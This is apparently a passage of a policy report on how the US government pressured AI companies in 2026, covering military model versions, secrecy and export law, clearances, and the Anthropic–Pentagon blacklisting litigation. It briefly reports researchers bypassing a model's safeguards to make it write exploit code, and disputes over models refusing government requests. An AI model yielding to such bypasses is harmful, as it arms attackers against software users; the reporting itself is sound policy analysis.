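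Companies also make military-only versions of their models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of two of them on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, on 31 August. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* gives their names as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in June 2025, and said that these models refused less often when given classified material. Companies can make such changes late in training, or in the instructions and filters around a model, without repeating the enormous first stage in which the model learns from general text.

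In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause in the released papers asking for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told Biddle's outlet that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this hours later. At the least, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to change how its model behaves, which goes beyond buying a finished product.

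The original 2025 contracts already went beyond that. The Intercept found that all four companies agreed to terms that include "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies may also receive briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". These terms show that both sides expected military needs to influence development from the start. An engineer who hears in a secret briefing what the armed forces need can steer a project towards it without copying any classified files. The contracts don't show that this has happened, though later versions list additional products whose descriptions the government has redacted.

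### What secrecy law can reach

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order behind most classification, does not by itself let the government classify a powerful training method that a company developed with its own money on its own computers and wants to publish. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, pays others to produce for it, or controls. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The company's method would fit that category, but the government would not own or control it.

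If engineers develop a method for the Pentagon under a contract, officials may classify it as information produced for the government. A method that the company already had stays private, even if officials classify details of how it performs on secret data. The difficult case is a private method that engineers improve during secret work. They can't forget the improvement when they return to the company's main model, but they aren't allowed to use or discuss it there.

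The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, reaches much further. It restricts data on designing nuclear weapons and producing nuclear material, and most lawyers read it as covering such data whoever creates it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. The act could cover a model's answer that contained a workable bomb design, or a dataset of such designs, but not a general method for training models, which isn't data about nuclear weapons even if a weapons laboratory finds it useful.

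The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order private inventors to keep an invention secret, but only if they apply for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order. Each order lasts up to a year but can be renewed, and violating it can lead to prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. An AI company could receive one if it tried to patent a training method, but companies usually keep their best methods as trade secrets, which the act does not cover. A secrecy order also does not give the government any say in what the company trains next.

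The government would therefore probably need a new law, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, to make private AI research secret against a company's will, and that law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Export controls are a partial substitute, since they can forbid a company from sharing certain technology with foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. For now, classified development requires the company's consent, which it gives by signing a contract or accepting government help.

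### Protecting the weights

Help against spies is the government offer that an AI company would find hardest to refuse. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can strip out its safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting weights from a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. Even a company with good security engineers can't tap a foreign intelligence service's communications to learn what that service is planning.

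*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the fullest case for bringing security clearances into AI labs. It says that frontier companies' security is far below what they would need against the best foreign spies, and that insiders are a big part of the problem. It notes that a large fraction of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party is known to pressure people through their family and financial ties. Clearance investigations look for such ties. The report also warns that hardware from existing supply chains could bring hidden Chinese components into a national project's data centres, which vetting researchers would not prevent.

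Some of the evidence is secondhand. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that a former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two vulnerabilities. The researcher said a colleague had reported one of them on the company's internal chat months before anyone dealt with it. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated, and Gladstone acknowledged that security had improved somewhat over the previous year.

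The general argument holds even if these particular flaws are gone. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, calls the problem a market failure. A company that spends enough to stop China's best hackers falls behind competitors that don't, although the whole country would benefit from the protection. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones" where the government would help developers build secure data centres. In exchange for such help, officials could reasonably ask to inspect the site and vet its staff.

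This could spread clearances further than any Pentagon contract has. A unit that supports analysts can be small, but the people with access to an unreleased model's weights are the core of the research staff. Agencies that share secret warnings about foreign hackers also need someone at the company who is cleared to receive them, and whoever must act on a warning needs to know at least part of it. The company could end up with a cleared workforce in guarded buildings even though all its methods were still legally ordinary trade secrets.

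Most of this remains a proposal. The government advises AI companies on security. The early access they may give it under the June order comes with conditions on confidentiality and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). There is no public sign that any frontier company has had to get security clearances for its main research staff in exchange for protection.

Clearances are also an imperfect defence. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, held a Top Secret clearance. Without checking anyone's citizenship, a company can limit how many people can copy the weights, record every access and cap the speed at which data leaves the building. These measures work against hackers as well as disloyal employees. Vetting adds the most protection where a few people must have broad access and nobody can watch them closely.

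### Researchers who cannot get a clearance

Only US citizens are eligible for a full clearance. Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information, lets agencies give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a specific project. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only material that the US government would be willing to release to their home country. A British researcher might qualify for some projects, but the exception is of almost no use to a Chinese researcher.

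Frontier companies don't publish the nationalities of their researchers, so the available figures are approximations. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. In July 2025, an investor posted a list of 44 people said to be Meta's superintelligence team. The list is more direct evidence about a frontier company, but it is unconfirmed. According to the investor, half came from China and three-quarters were first-generation immigrants.

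Both counts measure where people came from, so they may include immigrants who have become citizens and can get clearances. The counts still show why a rule that suits an aircraft factory would be drastic in an AI laboratory. They are consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' double-digit percentage estimate for Chinese nationals, and the share of non-citizens from all countries must be larger.

U.S. citizens waited about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance in 2024 and 2025, although in 2004 Congress had set a goal of 60 days for most clearances. Officials can speed up important cases and grant interim access, but they can do much less for a researcher on a temporary visa, who must first become a citizen. That researcher needs permanent residence, for which Indian and Chinese applicants often wait years, and then usually has to wait another five years before applying for citizenship.

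As a rough illustration, suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them non-citizens, and one in ten citizens fails or refuses vetting. If everyone near the next model needed a clearance, 630 people would remain, and many would wait months for theirs. The other 370 would keep doing AI research. Some would join American competitors not covered by the rule, and some would take what they know to other countries, possibly including China.

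The American lead is too short to absorb much of this. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December, the writer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best models on public sale. An eight-month wait for clearances is longer than either gap. A short lead also weakens the argument for putting the security of weights above everything else, because a thief gains only a few months. That would change if a company trained a model far more capable than its rivals' models.

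The Federation of American Scientists describes a smaller version of the same trade-off in federal research-security rules, which it says are costly and exclude talented researchers with global connections. It proposes shifting protection towards the riskiest technologies and the private companies that hold most of them. An AI company following that approach would vet the few dozen people who can copy the model weights, but not the rest of the laboratory's staff.

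As long as people with foreign passports do much of the best research, officials who want frontier models have a strong reason not to require security clearances throughout the laboratory. That could change if the government relaxed its clearance rules, as it did when it let refugees from Germany and Italy work on the first atomic bomb. It could also change if AI systems did most of the research. A small cleared team might then be enough to supervise them, and the risk of losing foreign staff would no longer protect a company from being absorbed into secret work.

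### What outsiders can still see

Even when secrecy stays in a small unit, it removes evidence that outsiders would use to check what officials and companies tell them. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in its agreements with eight AI companies. Companies can be just as secretive when no law requires it. The Intercept reported that when someone online asked for the wording of OpenAI's contract, Mulligan answered that she was not obligated to share it.

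Expertise inside the government doesn't fully replace outside scrutiny, because much of it comes from the suppliers. Under the 2025 contracts, AI companies brief the Pentagon on the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the companies' forecasts so far have been supported by little evidence. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, since they know their unreleased models best. But part of their advice comes in classified briefings, where independent researchers can't point out mistakes.

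Secret testing creates a similar problem among the companies. Only a handful of them were present when the White House discussed its framework for testing new models, according to Fortune (2026), and smaller developers fear that rules they can't read will favour the largest firms. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that even unclassified details need not go to everyone. A Semafor columnist defended the government, arguing that its methods are so immature that there is little to hide yet. If so, publishing them now would carry the least risk, since foreign spies would learn almost nothing, and outside researchers could help fix the tests.

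## What happened when a supplier refused the Pentagon's terms?

The lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced the fullest public account of how the US government treats an AI company that rejects its terms. Much of that account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result a month later in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

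### Two limits

Anthropic allowed its military customers more than its ordinary ones. By January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Officials had shown no sign of finding the limits dangerous, and the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

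In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Dario Amodei defended the limit on weapons mainly on technical grounds, saying Claude wasn't reliable enough given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For instance, no agency has enough analysts to read millions of people's public posts and commercial records, but a model could do it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

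The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to a supplier having the final say. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any wider role in military decisions. Still, an officer could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier for permission during an operation.

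### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it.

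Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the company's limits. These threats contradict each other, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to keep and too valuable to lose.

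Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic didn't help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, since it supplies cloud services to both.

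Agencies with no role in warfare obeyed within days, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Yet the negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation papers, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

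### One decision under two laws

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic. Each allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from certain purchases if the secretary finds in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The laws define the danger differently and send disputes to different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
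|---|---|---|
| Origin | Drafted in 2010 over fears of attacks through global technology suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
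| Where Anthropic sued | A federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review such action |
| Result in 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive one of the main documents, a determination dated 3 March, until 19 March.

The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, in an order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect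 of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. Pentagon contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

### The finding of retaliation

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

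The order of events strongly supported Anthropic's case. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties one day after Amodei's public refusal. The only document explaining the security risk, a four-page memorandum by Michael, is dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. In it, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

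Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not do this. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's email of 4 March and with officials' later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

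The government replied that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without penalty, and that it acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company. She also noted that the government had said in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract's terms. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by signing. That inference is open to question, because Hegseth had offered on 24 February to spare Anthropic the penalties if it signed.

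Lin also ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before punishing it, and that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott the company. She rejected one claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk reported that she also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. But she treated the ban on Anthropic across the government and among all defence contractors as a use of the state's power to punish.

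The victory did not restore Anthropic's Pentagon business. A week later Michael wrote that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

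### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the remaining designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that a 2018 law about supply-chain threats covers a company that openly restricts its own product, because the law refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and doesn't mention motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", they wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

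The D.C. Circuit majority said that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain things, and that such restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests more than once. It added that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, because one that the government cited repeatedly in California was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

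The majority had a better answer to Anthropic's point that it has no "kill switch" for models already installed, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The armed forces need new versions, and each one gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will do. But every company that trains models has the same chance with its own. Anthropic differed from OpenAI and Google because it refused to allow all lawful uses and because of the doubts that followed the operation abroad.

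The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company later received the Pentagon's reasons, responded and lost. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

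The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the conflict between the courts. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic did not fit the narrower definition in the older law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, even though both were looking largely at the same memorandum by Michael. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while Katsas and Rao saw a failed contract negotiation.

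In her dissent, Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also described the choice facing whichever company replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

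On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases are weak support for the prediction, since full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

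Congress could settle part of the dispute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California, mentions a pending defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide when the country fights and what its forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier added its own rules, a commander planning an operation would have to know which companies' software was involved and what each company's executives believed about war. Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He criticises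 Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

A supplier's rules can also change. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". An army that accepted two limits in 2026 might face a third in 2027, after rebuilding its systems around the product. The legal news site Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation soon after Hegseth announced it, but conceded that Claude raised some real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

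Anthropic's case rests on a seller's freedom to decide what it sells. A company may refuse to supply its product for a task it thinks the product will fail at, and it usually knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

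The phrase "all lawful uses" also gives the executive branch more freedom than it seems to. Officials often make the first judgement about what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and a court might never review it. If no law addresses a new kind of surveillance, a contract allowing all lawful uses permits it. Congress could close such gaps, but a company asked to supply the tool before Congress acts must decide whether to help.

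The argument about reliability supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. A model may be very good at sorting Americans' personal records, and that ability would make mass surveillance possible. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was a moral judgement about government policy. A company may still refuse to take part, but it can't claim special expertise about how a democracy should balance privacy and security.

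A company may decide what it sells without challenging the government's right to decide what its forces do. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Hegseth pointed out that he had other vendors, so the two sides could have parted in February without a lawsuit. The legal fight was about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

Anthropic's contract terms worked almost like rules for the armed forces while Claude had no known rival on the Pentagon's classified networks. Once OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic's terms limited only its own product. The Pentagon's complaint that a private company held a veto was therefore strongest before February 2026 and became much weaker as other companies' models arrived.

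### Exclusion instead of a takeover

The dispute supports one part of the control argument, that a state will reject a supplier's veto once its forces rely on a product. The military had used Claude since 2024 under stricter terms than Anthropic offered in 2026. The Pentagon stopped tolerating such restrictions as it prepared to spread AI across the whole department, and after a question about the Maduro raid alarmed its leaders. Hegseth then raised the possibility of compelling the company.

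The government ended up with less control over Anthropic than it had before. It gave up its contract and the influence it had over the product as a customer. Anthropic kept its shareholders, managers and research plans, and the Pentagon gained no board seat or say in what the company would train next. Officials excluded the company because they could get similar models from its rivals. Replacing Claude proved slow and unpopular, but it was probably easier than forcing an unwilling company to keep improving a model for them.

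The exclusion involved some compulsion. Trump and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while they banned it from other government work. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody found out whether the president could have forced it to help.

Excluding one supplier can also give the state power over those that remain. Executives at OpenAI and Google could see that refusing a contract term might lead to a public attack by the president, frightened customers and a long court case. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a future secretary will be able to threaten any technology supplier in the same way without proving bad intent. The effect has limits, however. OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance to its own agreement after the blacklisting, and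 the Pentagon accepted them.

Judges restrained the government's most far-reaching measures, which sought to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from private companies that also work for the military. They did not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and neither court suggested that it could. A company with large commercial sales can survive losing the Pentagon's business if it keeps its other customers, but one that earned most of its money from defence would have had far more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

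The dispute also strengthened the case for models that the government builds or owns. If the danger is that whoever trains a model can shape what it will refuse to do, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI only changes which company has that power. The Pentagon could remove the danger by training its own model, or reduce it by retraining a model whose weights anyone can download. The national security memorandum quoted in Small Wars Journal already lets agencies develop their own systems.

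Owning a model would not make it reliable. Government engineers would find its workings just as opaque, and would have to discover for themselves the faults that Anthropic had warned about. They would also have to keep up with companies that release better models every few months and pay researchers far more than the civil service does. An older or smaller government model may be good enough to sort one type of radar image, but the government would need a research organisation close to the frontier to find unknown security flaws. Such an organisation could become a state-run AGI project without the government taking over any company.

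## What powers over AI companies has the US government used or claimed?

The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was one of several ways the US government put pressure on AI companies in 2026. Officials also examined models before launch, forced two of them offline for more than two weeks, and threatened to compel a supplier under a Korean War-era law. The powers the government has used or claimed range from examining a model to owning the company that makes it. They rest on different laws, and several would exist even if the military had never bought AI products.

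### Information about models

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is best known for putting military orders first, but it also lets the president demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to require AI developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, along with their security measures and safety-test results. For models trained mainly on biological data the threshold was a thousand times lower, because officials feared such models could help someone design a pathogen. Critics objected that a law about defence supplies couldn't support a general safety regime. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The law did not change, so a later president could try to impose similar requirements.

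By late 2026 the White House was relying on promises instead. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump in September. It centred on independent audits and stronger internal controls. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors have some reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays them, and a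 nonbinding accord gives officials no way to penalise missed deadlines.

### Early access

Pre-release testing gives officials more than a report does, because they can use the model themselves. An early draft of the June 2026 executive order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped that draft in May after weeks of internal conflict, and Trump signed a milder version on 2 June.

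Under the order, the director of the NSA uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give agencies access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days can therefore end well before the public gets the model. The order rests on the president's authority over his own agencies and puts no duty on companies. The White House included a clause that prevents the section from being read as authorising mandatory licensing. But the clause doesn't affect other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one to impose a licence requirement.

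Companies had reasons to take part even if they were not required to. The British defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that early-access status could help a company win government contracts, and that a company that has just been through a supply-chain designation has little leverage to refuse. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray subtitled *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews were really voluntary.

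*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model after a preview that the government had required. If so, officials were already exercising a power that the president's order disclaims. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy.

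### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

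The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. In his view, the bypass could produce a working cyberweapon.

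Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the result is correct, the restriction did little to keep the ability from foreign hackers, who could use a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off.

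Commerce lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

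By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, engineers to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with agencies. Still, within three weeks and without any new law, the government had got Anthropic to change a commercial product and promise more help with testing future ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

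### Is using a model an export?

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The legal site Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

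It is doubtful that this law covers people who use a model over the internet, since they send questions and receive answers but never see the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which Commerce has classified as a service outside the export rules. The essay also notes that Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited is about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

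The government's best reply is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. The rival then gains some of the technology without access to the weights. But Commerce has said in the past that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. He found the argument strongest for model weights, but thought it might also apply to particular answers that would help someone build a controlled cyberweapon. He noted, however, that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January extending export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on 23 June, a week before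 Commerce lifted it.

Even a letter with a weak legal basis can work. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company challenging one has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. The case can easily take longer than the few months a model stays ahead of its competitors.

Emil Michael of the Pentagon later threatened to use the same tool more widely. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports an interview in which he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers to check AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. Michael can't send such a letter himself, because the power belongs to Commerce. His threat could also help a company in court, because it suggests that officials would be punishing a refusal rather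 than responding to a dangerous export. The success of that argument might depend on what the company had refused. Judge Lin treated Anthropic's public criticism as protected speech, but the D.C. Circuit saw the rejection of a contract term as an ordinary business decision.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Michael is a member of the task force on AI that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, and its members include the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations,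 public interest groups and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, a much broader group than a weapons programme would need (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The force has no known power to inspect a company or stop a release, and a president can't create such a power by setting up a committee. Its members have powers through their own offices. The defence secretary can exclude suppliers from military contracts. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business and can prosecute firms that deceive the public, possibly including those that break published safety promises. The force's main known action so far has been to set the December deadlines for audits and controls.

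### Bills to put the power over releases into law

In the last weeks of 2026, members of Congress proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with a system set out in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

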